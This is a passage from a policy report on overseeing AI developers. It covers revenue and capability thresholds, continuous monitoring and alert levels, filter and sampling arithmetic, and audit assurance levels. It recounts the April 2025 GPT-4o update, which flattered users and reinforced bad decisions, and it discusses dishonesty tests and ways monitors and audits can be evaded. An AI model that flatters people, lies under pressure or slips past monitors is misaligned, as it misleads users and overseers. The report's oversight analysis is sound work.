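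Supervisors could see that the bank was about to cross the threshold, but they held back, partly because senior officials didn't want them to impose the stricter rules early. Staff described a "cliff effect" when the bank finally crossed it. Old ratings also delayed them. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes a letter from April 2020 that called the bank's risk-management function immature and short of authority, tools and resources. Yet supervisors rated its management satisfactory. The new team considered a downgrade in late 2021 but thought it needed more evidence to overturn a rating that was only months old. Supervisors downgraded the bank's management rating in August 2022, seven months before the bank failed.

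This is one case, and growth was only part of the cause. The bank put much of its new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Its growth was therefore mainly in securities, a kind of growth that Fahlenbrach and colleagues found harmless on average. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, which gave customers a strong reason to withdraw their money quickly. A slower-growing bank with the same bonds and customers might have failed too. But as one person told the inspector general, "rapid growth always exposes cracks", and this bank's controls and supervisors both fell behind.

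### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

An AI developer's controls can fall behind similarly. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose almost fivefold in a year, and Grok reportedly had two or three safety staff for tens of millions of users. Early figures can also make a growing developer look safer than it is, as they did with the fast-growing banks. If reports of misuse arrive faster than staff can read them, the number of confirmed incidents per user will fall, and the product will seem to be getting safer.

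The comparison is weaker when it comes to why companies grow. A bank often grows by accepting borrowers that others have turned away, which also makes it riskier. An AI developer may grow without loosening its safeguards, because its model has improved or become cheaper to run. But it may also grow by cutting testing short or removing a filter that annoyed customers. A regulator that sees rapid growth should find out which of these happened.

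There is also much less evidence for AI. The FDIC fitted its formula to decades of bank failures, but there are few large AI developers and no agreed definition of failure, so a similar formula would be guesswork. A regulator could not use the 10% threshold unchanged either, because almost any successful AI developer would exceed it.

For now, fast growth is a good reason to inspect an AI developer, but not to penalise one. Growth is more informative when compared with the company's capacity to manage it. A developer whose users have tripled is more worrying if the same ten people still handle every report than if its safety staff have tripled too.

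### How late is a test based on last year's revenue?

The heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois depend on revenue in the preceding calendar year. Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model and its run rate reaches $500 million on 1 January 2029. If it is growing tenfold a year at a steady pace, it took in about $195 million in 2028, so it stays in the lower tier throughout 2029. It takes in about $1.95 billion that year, and the heavier duties begin on 1 January 2030, when its run rate is $5 billion.

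If the developer doubles in size every year instead of growing tenfold, the duties still begin on the same day, after a one-year wait, but its run rate is then only $1 billion.

Illinois allows another 90 days before the duty to have an audit begins, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. By then, the faster developer has a run rate of $8.8 billion and the slower one has a run rate of $1.2 billion. The audit then takes more time. Ninety days can matter even more than in this example, since Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first three months of 2026.

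The wait depends on when in the year a developer's run rate passes $500 million. At tenfold annual growth, a developer needs a run rate of about $128 million on 1 January to take in $500 million that year. If it starts just above that level, the duties begin about five months after its run rate passes $500 million, when it has reached $1.3 billion. A developer that starts just below waits another year, by which time its run rate is almost $13 billion. For a developer that doubles every year, the wait is about 6 to 18 months, and its run rate when the duties begin is between $690 million and $1.4 billion.

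### Faster tests

Legislators could keep the $500 million threshold and measure revenue differently. The table applies several tests to the same two developers.

| Revenue test | Duties begin | Run rate then, if growing tenfold a year | Run rate then, if doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the current calendar year | 1 January 2029 | $500m | $500m |
| Latest month, multiplied by 12 | 1 February 2029 | $610m | $530m |
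| Latest quarter, multiplied by four | 1 April 2029 | $880m | $590m |
| Past 12 months, checked every quarter | 1 July 2029 | $1.6bn | $710m |
| Preceding calendar year | 1 January 2030 | $5bn | $1bn |
| Preceding calendar year, plus 90 days | 1 April 2030 | $8.8bn | $1.2bn |

A monthly test is quick, but a one-off payment can easily distort it. Suppose a company with steady revenue of $400 million a year receives a one-off payment of $15 million. Its revenue for that month, multiplied by 12, is $580 million, which puts it over the threshold. A quarterly test gives $460 million, which is below the threshold. The quarterly test seems the best compromise, since it adds a delay of only three months for the faster developer and most companies of this size will already produce quarterly accounts for their investors.

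An accurate forecast removes the delay. However, a company has a reason to forecast too low, and even an honest revenue forecast depends on customers' decisions. Spending should be easier to predict than revenue, because the company decides it and has to arrange for chips and electricity well in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test for research spending counts spending planned for the current year. Under this test, if a company spent $200 million in 2028 and budgets $2 billion for 2029, its duties begin at the start of 2029, possibly before it trains its first dangerous model. If the law counted only past spending, they would begin a year later.

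A company could still budget $900 million and then spend $1.5 billion. The law could require it to notify the regulator as soon as its plans change, and the regulator could later compare the budget with the accounts. A company that repeatedly underestimated its spending would have to explain why.

### Starting before the threshold

Even with a faster test, a developer still faces all the heavier duties at once. It has to hire people and write a safety framework, and the regulator has to get to know the company. An official told the Federal Reserve's inspector general that supervisors should be able to bring in extra expertise earlier, for example when a growing bank reaches $75 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank probably passed that level in 2020, roughly two years before its new supervisory team was complete. The Federal Reserve agreed to develop ways for its two groups of supervisors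 to work together as banks approach the $100 billion threshold.

A fixed early step works less well for AI developers because their growth rates differ widely. If preparation began at a run rate of $250 million, a developer that doubles every year would have a year to prepare for the $500 million threshold, while one that grows tenfold every year would have less than four months.

It would be better to fix the amount of time for preparation. A developer could begin preparing once its current growth would take it over the threshold within a year. That happens at $250 million for the developer that is doubling and at $50 million for the one growing tenfold. During that year, it might appoint someone to be responsible for risk, draft its framework and have an auditor do a trial run, with no penalties for what the auditor finds.

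Many start-ups that grow tenfold one year will stall the next, so some of this preparation would prove unnecessary, which is a good reason to keep it cheap. The law should also state the preparatory duties explicitly, because a regulator should not enforce duties that a company doesn't yet have. The bank supervisors' worry about applying rules early was reasonable for the same reason.

### Reassessing after a doubling or a jump in ability

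A developer over the threshold also needs to know when to repeat its assessments. A simple rule would be to reassess each time the number of users doubles. Growing from 1 million users to a billion takes about ten doublings, so the developer would do about ten assessments whether this took three years or twenty. At tenfold yearly growth, it would reassess every 3.6 months. At 20% yearly growth, it would reassess only every 3.8 years, which is too long, because the model and the ways people misuse it can change while the number of users hardly does. The rule therefore needs a maximum interval, perhaps a year.

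With this rule, the user numbers behind the latest assessment would never be wrong by much more than a factor of two. The error could exceed two because the developer keeps growing during the assessment. If an assessment takes two months, a developer growing tenfold a year will have almost 50% more users at the end of it than at the beginning.

Most of these assessments could be light. The developer would redo its calculations and check whether the new users differ from the existing ones, and it would need new tests only if they did.

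Assessment also needs triggers for changes that user counts don't capture, such as a new model being much better at hacking or a developer giving its internal agents access to more computers. The triggers could be a ten-point rise in a hacking score or permission for a model to run code outside a test environment. Specific triggers like these leave less room for argument than the "critical impact" test in the EU's Digital Services Act.

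Developers should have to run the same light test on every new version, so that they can't avoid a trigger based on test scores by not testing.

### Do thresholds discourage growth?

A common objection to any threshold is that companies will stay small to avoid it, and some do. Many French labour laws apply only to companies with 50 or more employees, which must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) estimated that these laws cost such companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

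French manufacturers cluster just below the threshold. Garicano and colleagues found that, in a typical pair of years, 12% of companies with exactly 49 employees still had 49 the next year, while only 4% of those with 47 still had 47. Companies just under the threshold were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some would otherwise have grown. The estimated loss to the French economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Much of the larger figure comes from unemployment caused by rigid wages, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a rule for a few AI developers.

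American companies have avoided crossing a regulatory threshold based on the value of their shares. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check the result. The securities regulator repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies whose shares held by outside investors were worth less than $75 million. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies had an incentive to stay below $75 million.

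Gao and colleagues compared the exempt companies with slightly larger ones that already had to comply, before and after the new law. The exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. The regulator measured their value on one day a year, at the end of the second financial quarter. In that quarter, they released more bad news and reported lower earnings, which would have pushed down their share prices in time for the measurement. But the avoidance seems to have been modest overall, and there was little sign of it after 2009.

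A fast-growing AI developer would rarely benefit from staying under a revenue threshold. Suppose the threshold is $500 million, the heavier duties above it cost $5 million a year, and the developer keeps 20% of any extra revenue as profit. Staying just below the threshold is more profitable only if the developer's revenue would otherwise have been less than $525 million. A developer whose revenue doubles every year passes through that range in less than four weeks. If the duties cost $50 million a year, the range extends to $750 million, and the same developer takes seven months to pass through it. More expensive duties therefore give more companies a reason to stay below the threshold, and phasing the duties in weakens that reason at each step.

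A developer near the threshold is more likely to make small adjustments to its accounts than to stop growing. It could delay some bills from December to January, much as the American companies timed their bad news. Checking every quarter would make this harder to keep up. Averaging over four quarters would make it harder still, but an average of this kind delayed the closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by six months. A law could instead apply the duties after one quarter above the threshold and lift them only after four quarters below it.

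Avoidance is a more serious problem for the training compute threshold than for a revenue threshold. Some leading models already fall below the compute threshold, so a developer may give up very little by staying under it. To stay under a revenue threshold, a developer would have to turn customers away.

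## How does lightweight continuous monitoring work, and what does it miss?

A rule that requires a growing developer to reassess when its users double, or when its model's score on a hacking test jumps, works only if somebody is counting the users and running the test. Continuous monitoring means doing this routinely. It takes few resources to repeat and works well for common problems that people know how to measure, but it is much worse at catching rare failures and harms that nobody thought to look for.

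### Choosing indicators in pairs

A developer first chooses risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for a risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test. Campos and colleagues propose pairing each one with a control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, such as the number of conversations each month in which users get past them. In their fictional example of such a pair, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must be protected against theft to a specified level, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

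Either number can mislead without the other. A filter that lets through one harmful request in a hundred is reassuring while the model's attack code doesn't work, but much less so once it does.

Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch for changes outside the company, such as criminals using language models more or programmers building better tools to attach to the models. These changes are harder to track automatically than test scores, but a small team could follow most of them by reading the security press.

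The right indicators depend on the product. For a companion chatbot popular with teenagers, one useful indicator would be the share of conversations in which a tester posing as a teenager gets a harmful reply.

### Setting the alert below the danger level

An alert set at the danger level comes too late, because the developer then has a dangerous model and no safeguard ready. The alert needs a safety margin below that level, and its size depends mostly on how fast the score is rising and how long the safeguard takes to build.

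Suppose the danger level is the 60% in the Cybench example, and a developer's scores have been rising by four points a month. The developer tests monthly and would need three months to put the extra security in place. The score could rise by 16 points between the last test below the alert level and the day the security is ready, so the alert level should be no higher than 44%. Attackers may also get more out of the model than the developer's testers did, perhaps by giving it better tools, which might add another eight points. Cybench has only 40 exercises, so two unlucky results would lower the score by five points. Allowing for both lowers the alert level to 31%.

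If the scores rise by eight points a month instead, the same calculation puts the alert threshold at 15%. Many models would trigger that alert immediately, so the developer might as well start building the security now.

If the first developer tested weekly instead of monthly, it could raise its alert from 31% to only 34%, because most of the delay is in building the safeguard. If it prepared enough to cut the building time from three months to one, it could raise the alert to 39% while still testing monthly.

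Google DeepMind has used this idea in its early-warning evaluations. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework provided for an "alert threshold", meant to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Later that year, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for hacking without reaching the dangerous level. It thought a revised model might reach that level within a few months, and sped up its work on safeguards. The alert worked as intended in this case, although the company had both set the threshold and judged the result.

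### Who collects the data, and who acts on an alert

Much of the data can come from software the developer already uses. A script can run the hacking test on every new version of the model, and another can count blocked requests and closed accounts each night. Campos and colleagues propose testing both during training and after release, at fixed time intervals and whenever training compute has grown by a set proportion. The fixed intervals are needed because people keep finding ways to improve what a finished model can do. Testers should try as hard as a real attacker would, since a weaker effort produces a low score and no alert.

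Each risk then needs someone responsible for it. Campos and colleagues propose making a senior manager the owner of each risk and keeping a register that lists every risk's level before and after safeguards, its indicators and the planned next steps. They would put a different executive in charge of the risk management process, so that the person advising on a decision isn't the one making it. A company of a dozen people won't have a chief risk officer, but one person can still own the hacking risk and another can check that the tests ran.

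The developer should also decide in advance what to do about each alert. In the Cybench example, if the score rises above 31%, the owner might have to order a fuller test within a week and start work on the extra security at the same time. At 60%, the company would not release the model without that security. Campos and colleagues go further and would halt development if the required safeguard can't be achieved. Writing this down early matters because an alert is most likely to come just before a launch, when the people deciding have the strongest reasons to explain it away.

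An alert usually leads to a closer look. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, works this way. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute, the number of people with access or other measures. They widen or deepen the assessment if the results warrant it. Whatever the results, they must do a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

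### How developers set their triggers

Small developers can use a single cheap benchmark to decide when to start more expensive safety work. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Under its policy, as METR quotes it, if a model scores above 50% at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full set of tests for dangerous abilities, and planned safeguards, to the policy before it does much more development or releases the model to the public. If it hasn't developed adequate tests by then, it must halt development until they are ready.

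This monitoring takes almost no effort while the models are weak, but it leaves little margin. According to METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench problems from April and May 2024. Magic's 50% trigger was therefore at about the level of a leading model of that time. A developer could also go from well below 50% to well above it in one training run, and learn this only after the run ended.

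METR still listed Magic's policy in December 2025, and Magic's website still linked to a safety page the following September. The company had grown more capable in the meantime. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a training run that cost about $4 million and produced a model that predicted unseen text and code better than the leading open-weight models Magic tested. Magic estimates that matching it with the methods of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, would have cost more than $100 million. The run used roughly 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Magic's own trigger may be the only one it is likely to reach soon. These results don't show whether it has done so, because predicting text is a different test from LiveCodeBench.

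NAVER, a large South Korean internet company, aimed to test its most capable models for loss-of-control risk every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold (NAVER, 2024). It suggested using computing power as a guide to performance. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published in July, contains neither the schedule nor the sixfold trigger.

Lee (2026) reported for the Korean news site Edaily that NAVER's new framework concentrates on services instead of models. This makes sense because NAVER now builds services from several models, some made by other companies, and a schedule for testing its own models would miss problems that come from the combination. The framework sorts services by how sensitive their field is, how broadly people use them and how much harm they could do. The riskiest get an assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards, but NAVER gives no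 interval for the later ones, so outsiders can't tell when one is overdue.

If NAVER measured performance by raw computing power, the sixfold trigger would miss gains from better methods, as the legal compute thresholds do. Magic, for example, says it matched one of DeepSeek's models with about a fiftieth of the compute. Some developers instead use "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods, but the adjustment is an estimate.

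The table gives the triggers that METR quoted in December 2025 for other developers.

| Developer | What led to a new or deeper assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| Microsoft | Set points in training and before release, and at least every six months |
| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
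| Amazon | Any major update that could meaningfully improve capabilities |
| OpenAI | Any release or update with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address |
| G42 | Failure of cheap preliminary tests to rule out a dangerous ability |

Anthropic's entry comes from version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced several times, most recently with version 3.4 in July 2026. Only the first two rows contain a number that an outsider could check. The other rows leave more to the company's judgement, so it can respond to something unexpected but can also decide that an improvement wasn't "material".

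G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below the danger level if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that has already been shown to be below that level. This lets a small developer rely on another company's results instead of paying for an expensive test itself. The presumption could be wrong if the small developer's model has a narrow strength that the benchmarks don't cover, for example because it was trained on unusual data.

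METR's template guards against one case of this by barring developers from the light regime if they train a model specially on chemical or biological data, whatever the model's scores. Other developers stay in it while their models score below thresholds for general ability and for particular dangers. METR leaves the thresholds blank but gives reference scores to help developers set them. On one test of laboratory protocols, for instance, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%, so a cautious developer would set its threshold somewhere below GPT-4o's score.

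Once a model reaches any threshold, the person responsible would tell the chief executive, the staff and an outside auditor, and the heavier rules would apply at once. Before then, the developer would forecast when its models will reach the thresholds and discuss the forecast with the auditor every three to six months. This would help a fast-growing company avoid some of the last-minute hiring caused by a sudden change of rules. METR's *Published company policies* describes such templates as illustrations, not recommendations.

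### How many conversations does somebody have to read?

Benchmarks show what a model can do when testers set it a task. A developer can sample real conversations to find out how often the model fails in ordinary use, but needs very large samples to detect rare failures.

To be 95% confident that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, a developer has to check about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no failures. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, *n* conversations would all be fine with probability 0.9999^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is 29,956. Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number needed.

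| Failure rate to rule out | Clean conversations needed | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 500,000 hours |

Five hundred hours of reading would take a dozen people about a week if they did nothing else. If they found one failure, they would need to read about 47,000 conversations in total to reach the same conclusion. If they overlooked half the failures, they would need 60,000 clean conversations instead of 30,000. No company's human readers could cover the last row.

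A start-up with 1,000 users may not have enough conversations to sample. If each user has one a day, the start-up needs a month to collect 30,000. Those conversations also come from the same 1,000 people, so they contain less information than conversations with 30,000 different people would. The result applies only to the people and uses in the sample, which is a problem if next month's new users are schoolchildren. Some business customers also don't let the developer keep their conversations, so it can't sample them later.

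Detecting a change is difficult too. If a company reads 30,000 conversations a week and the failure rate is one in 10,000, it will find three failures in an average week, but chance will often produce one or five. An alert set at eight failures would go off by chance in about 1% of weeks. If the failure rate then doubled, the alert would go off in only about a quarter of weeks, so the company would take about four weeks on average to notice. A developer growing tenfold a year would gain almost a fifth more users in that time.

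### What happens when software does the reading?

Most developers would use an automatic filter to scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a person. A filter can scan every conversation, which solves the sampling problem but introduces false alarms.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of bad conversations and wrongly flags only 1% of good ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is bad, a million conversations include 100 bad ones, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones, or about 105 false alarms for each bad conversation it catches. At a minute each, checking all the flags takes 168 hours. A company with a million conversations a day would need 21 people checking flags for eight hours every day.

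Good conversations are so common that even a small share of them outnumbers all the bad ones. A better filter therefore helps mainly if it flags fewer good conversations. Catching 99% of the bad ones instead of 95% would hardly change the ratio of good to bad among flagged conversations.

A developer could make the filter stricter about what it flags, or send the flagged conversations through a second, more careful filter. The table shows hypothetical results for a million conversations. The stricter filter catches half the bad conversations and wrongly flags one in 10,000 good ones. The second filter still flags 90% of the bad conversations it receives and 2% of the good ones.

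| Set-up | Bad conversations caught, out of 100 | False alarms | False alarms per true one | Hours of human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single filter | 95 | 9,999 | 105 | 168 |
| Stricter single filter | 50 | 100 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Two filters in sequence | 86 | 200 | 2.3 | 5 |

The two-filter set-up appears to offer good value and is probably the best choice for a small team. But that calculation relies on the second filter being able to correct the first one's mistakes. If both are language models with similar training, both may misclassify the same misleading conversation.

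The developer also has to know that the first filter catches 95% of bad conversations. It can't easily learn this from real use, because only about one in 200,000 of the unflagged conversations is bad. It can instead test the filter on bad conversations that its staff have written. If the filter catches 95 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 89% and 98%, but only for bad conversations like those. The test doesn't show whether the filter would catch a request that an attacker has disguised in a new way.

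For ordinary harms, the company can accept some misses and use the counts to see whether the harms are becoming more common. A filter that catches half the bad medical advice is still useful for this, provided the share it catches stays about the same. For a harm on the scale of a biological weapon, even a single miss may be unacceptable, so monitoring conversations can only supplement tests of what the model can do.

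### Evidence from the software industry

Software companies have long debated whether frequent automated checks can replace slower approval by people outside the team. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research programme now at Google that surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) combines four years of its surveys, with about 23,000 responses. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released changes less often, took longer over each change and recovered more slowly when something broke. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' did.

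DORA's 2019 report reached a similar conclusion from a new survey of about 1,000 people. Organisations with a heavyweight approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers, and DORA found no sign that the process reduced failures. DORA recommends that colleagues review each other's changes and that automated tests catch most errors.

This is fair evidence that an extra signature on every change does little good, but it is weaker evidence about AI risk. The surveys rely on people's reports about their own organisations, and the respondents were not a random sample. An organisation with fragile systems may also have introduced approvals because its changes kept failing, which would make approvals look worse than they are. Most importantly, engineers usually notice a failed software change quickly and can reverse it. If a model has helped somebody plan an attack, the developer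 may hear about it months later and can't undo it. Most approvers in these surveys also worked at the same company as the team, so the findings don't show what an independent auditor would add.

The US government is trying continuous checks in a setting closer to regulation, the FedRAMP programme, which approves cloud services for use by federal agencies. Under FedRAMP's older system, a service with a moderate security rating must satisfy 323 controls, and its provider explains in writing how it meets each one. An outside assessor examines the service before approval and every year afterwards.

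In March 2025, FedRAMP announced a new version called 20x, which began as a pilot for low-risk services and later expanded to moderate-risk ones. Providers show that they meet a shorter list of security indicators, and their systems produce much of the evidence automatically. For example, an assessor might once have read a policy document and looked at a few accounts, but a program can check every day that all staff accounts require a second form of identification. FedRAMP aimed to automate the checks for at least 80% of the requirements.

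For a question like that one, the automatic check is better because it covers every account and its results are never a year old. But experts largely agree on what a secure cloud setting looks like, and they don't agree to the same extent on what makes an AI system safe. Nobody can write a similar program to check that a chatbot treats distressed teenagers well. It is also too early to tell from the pilot whether the new approach is as safe as the old one. Faster approvals would show that the burden has fallen, but comparing security would take several years of breach records under both systems.

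### An update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people even when it shouldn't. It endorsed bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced users' anger or doubts. Users soon noticed and posted examples online. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

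OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes a model update that did well on automated tests and that a small group of users seemed to like in a trial. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks and released the update because of the good results. It later called this the wrong decision.

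A larger trial would have given OpenAI a more precise but equally misleading result. People often enjoy flattery, so a measure of how much they like a model can improve as the model becomes more sycophantic. User approval may also have contributed to the problem, since OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and thought this had weakened the influences that kept sycophancy in check.

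The update probably would not have set off the triggers in developers' safety frameworks either. Nearly all of them concern dangerous abilities, and the update changed how GPT-4o treated people without making it noticeably better at hacking or biology.

The most important warning came from testers who couldn't quantify it. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. The tests will help with sycophancy, but the promise is more useful because the next failure will probably be something else.

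Public complaints then acted as a backup, and they worked quickly because ChatGPT had so many users. If one user in 10,000 had posted a complaint, there would have been 50,000 complaints. A start-up with 1,000 users would most likely have had none, so small developers can't count on their users to report problems. They could instead have someone spend a few hours in open-ended conversation with each new version, without a checklist.

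### Developers check themselves

The developer usually chooses the indicators, sets the alert levels, runs the tests and interprets the results. It can make generous choices at every stage without lying. METR quotes two limits from xAI's framework that are clear and measurable, which is more than many developers offer, but they also show how much the choice of number matters. To be released, an xAI model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal test of biology and chemistry. It also had to stay below a 50% dishonesty rate on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, so a model that was dishonest in 49% of the test cases could pass.

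Bad news may also get lost inside the company. Campos and colleagues point out that managers at each level have reasons to pass on good results and leave out bad ones, so the people at the top may see little of what the staff know. An automatic dashboard that goes directly to the board would reduce this problem for the information it shows, but it would not have included the GPT-4o testers' remark that something felt off.

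Outside testers have found gaps in the systems that developers use to monitor their own models. A developer can make such gaps easier to find by publishing its indicators and alert levels before it runs the tests, so that it can't quietly change them afterwards. METR's template includes a version of this, in which the developer publishes its benchmark scores with each release and publicly announces any change to its thresholds. This takes little work, even for a developer with a dozen staff, but readers still have to trust that the developer ran the tests properly.

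## What does a compliance-style review add, and what does it cost?

An outside auditor can rerun a developer's tests, read its internal records and question its staff, so the public no longer has to rely on the developer's word. An auditor can also examine things that automated checks handle badly, such as whether anyone at the company really has the power to stop a launch. The review costs between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars a year, and few people have the skills to do it.

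### A review from start to finish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a full review of a leading developer should involve. Some of its authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they stand to gain from more auditing but also know its practical problems. The steps it describes could apply to the company that makes the coding chatbot.

The auditor and the company first agree on a scope. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover four kinds of risk: misuse of the chatbot, unintended chatbot behavior, theft of the model or users' data, and social harms such as addiction. They also want auditors to look at the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one product correctly can still misjudge the overall risk. The chatbot's filter may work well while the company's own engineers use a stronger model that has no filter. A thief might also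 copy the chatbot from a poorly guarded training computer and run it unfiltered.

Next the auditor writes down what will count as a pass. The industry has no accepted, detailed criteria, so auditors have to draw on laws, general standards and the company's own promises. If the company has promised that its filter stops three out of four hacking requests, the auditor decides in advance how many requests to send, how to disguise them and how to count partial answers. Neither side can then pick a convenient measure after seeing the results.

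The auditor needs documents such as incident reports, internal risk assessments and records of past release decisions, and interviews staff to learn what nobody wrote down. The auditor also needs to test the chatbot with and without its filter, to find out what would happen if the filter failed. The company can protect its secrets by lending the auditor a monitored laptop or a room on its premises. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor count the refusal against it, as is established practice in other kinds of audit.

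The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether the results match, then tries other attacks. The auditor also confirms that customers are using the version it tested, because a changed filter setting or a new tool can make the results irrelevant. The company must not train on the auditor's questions, or the next audit would measure how well the model had learned the answers.

The company sees a draft of the report and can correct factual errors. The final version gives the scope, the level of confidence, and the conclusions with the reasons for them, and it recommends fixes. The board gets the full report, and the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

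METR's work on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is an example of follow-up. METR reviewed the section on models that automate AI research, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the evidence, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report roughly as described in the updated review, and committed to publishing another review if the actual changes affected its opinions.

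METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's next risk report, from August, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Hearing this from an outsider is useful while the risk is still low and the company has time to prepare.

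### How sure can an auditor be?

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how closely an auditor looked and what could still be wrong. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Estimated cost |
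|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, some documents | No evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; gaps between policy and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; some of the model's inner workings, decision records, interviews across the company | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
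| AAL-3, high | Several years; any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

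At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence and can catch a company that reports only its best results. An auditor can find mistakes and carelessness at both levels, but a company determined to deceive the auditor could probably do so at either.

The two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are also meant to catch deception. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues think countries such as the US and China might eventually need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. In January 2026, they considered neither level feasible yet, but tentatively estimated that AAL-3 could be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

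They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which could include, for example, any company that has in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

These definitions depend on how good a model is, whereas the US state laws use training compute and revenue. The definitions would cover an efficient developer that stays below 10^26 FLOP, as well as a developer with only a dozen people and a good enough model. If that small developer had $2 million in revenue, an AAL-1 review would cost 15% to 30% of that revenue. A $1 million AAL-2 review would cost Anthropic about 0.006% of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

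### Internal audit

A company can get some of the same benefits more cheaply from internal audit, in which its own auditors examine how it manages risk and report to the board instead of to the managers they are checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that internal audit is standard at listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't require an internal audit department, but companies that sign it must make somebody responsible for telling the board whether the company's risk management is adequate.

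Gomez and colleagues divide auditing into three layers. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release, and its findings go out of date fastest. Auditing the surrounding systems, such as access controls and logs of what users do, costs less because ordinary IT auditors have most of the skills. Auditing governance, meaning who makes decisions and who can overrule them, is cheapest, and its findings last longer because governance changes slowly.

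A small developer could reasonably start with governance. An internal auditor at the coding chatbot's maker might spend two days finding out who can switch off the filter, whether anybody has done so, and who heard about it. Internal auditors also know the company and can look at secret material without taking it outside.

Internal audit is weak on independence because the auditor's salary and career depend on the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think it can provide credible assurance on its own. Gomez and colleagues cite a related worry that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders. In a company of a dozen people, the auditor may have helped build the filter.

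Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor on the staff who brings in outside specialists. A start-up could do something similar by hiring an outsider for a few days a year. Outside reviewers can also draw on a company's internal checks, as METR did when it considered a draft internal review at Anthropic.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

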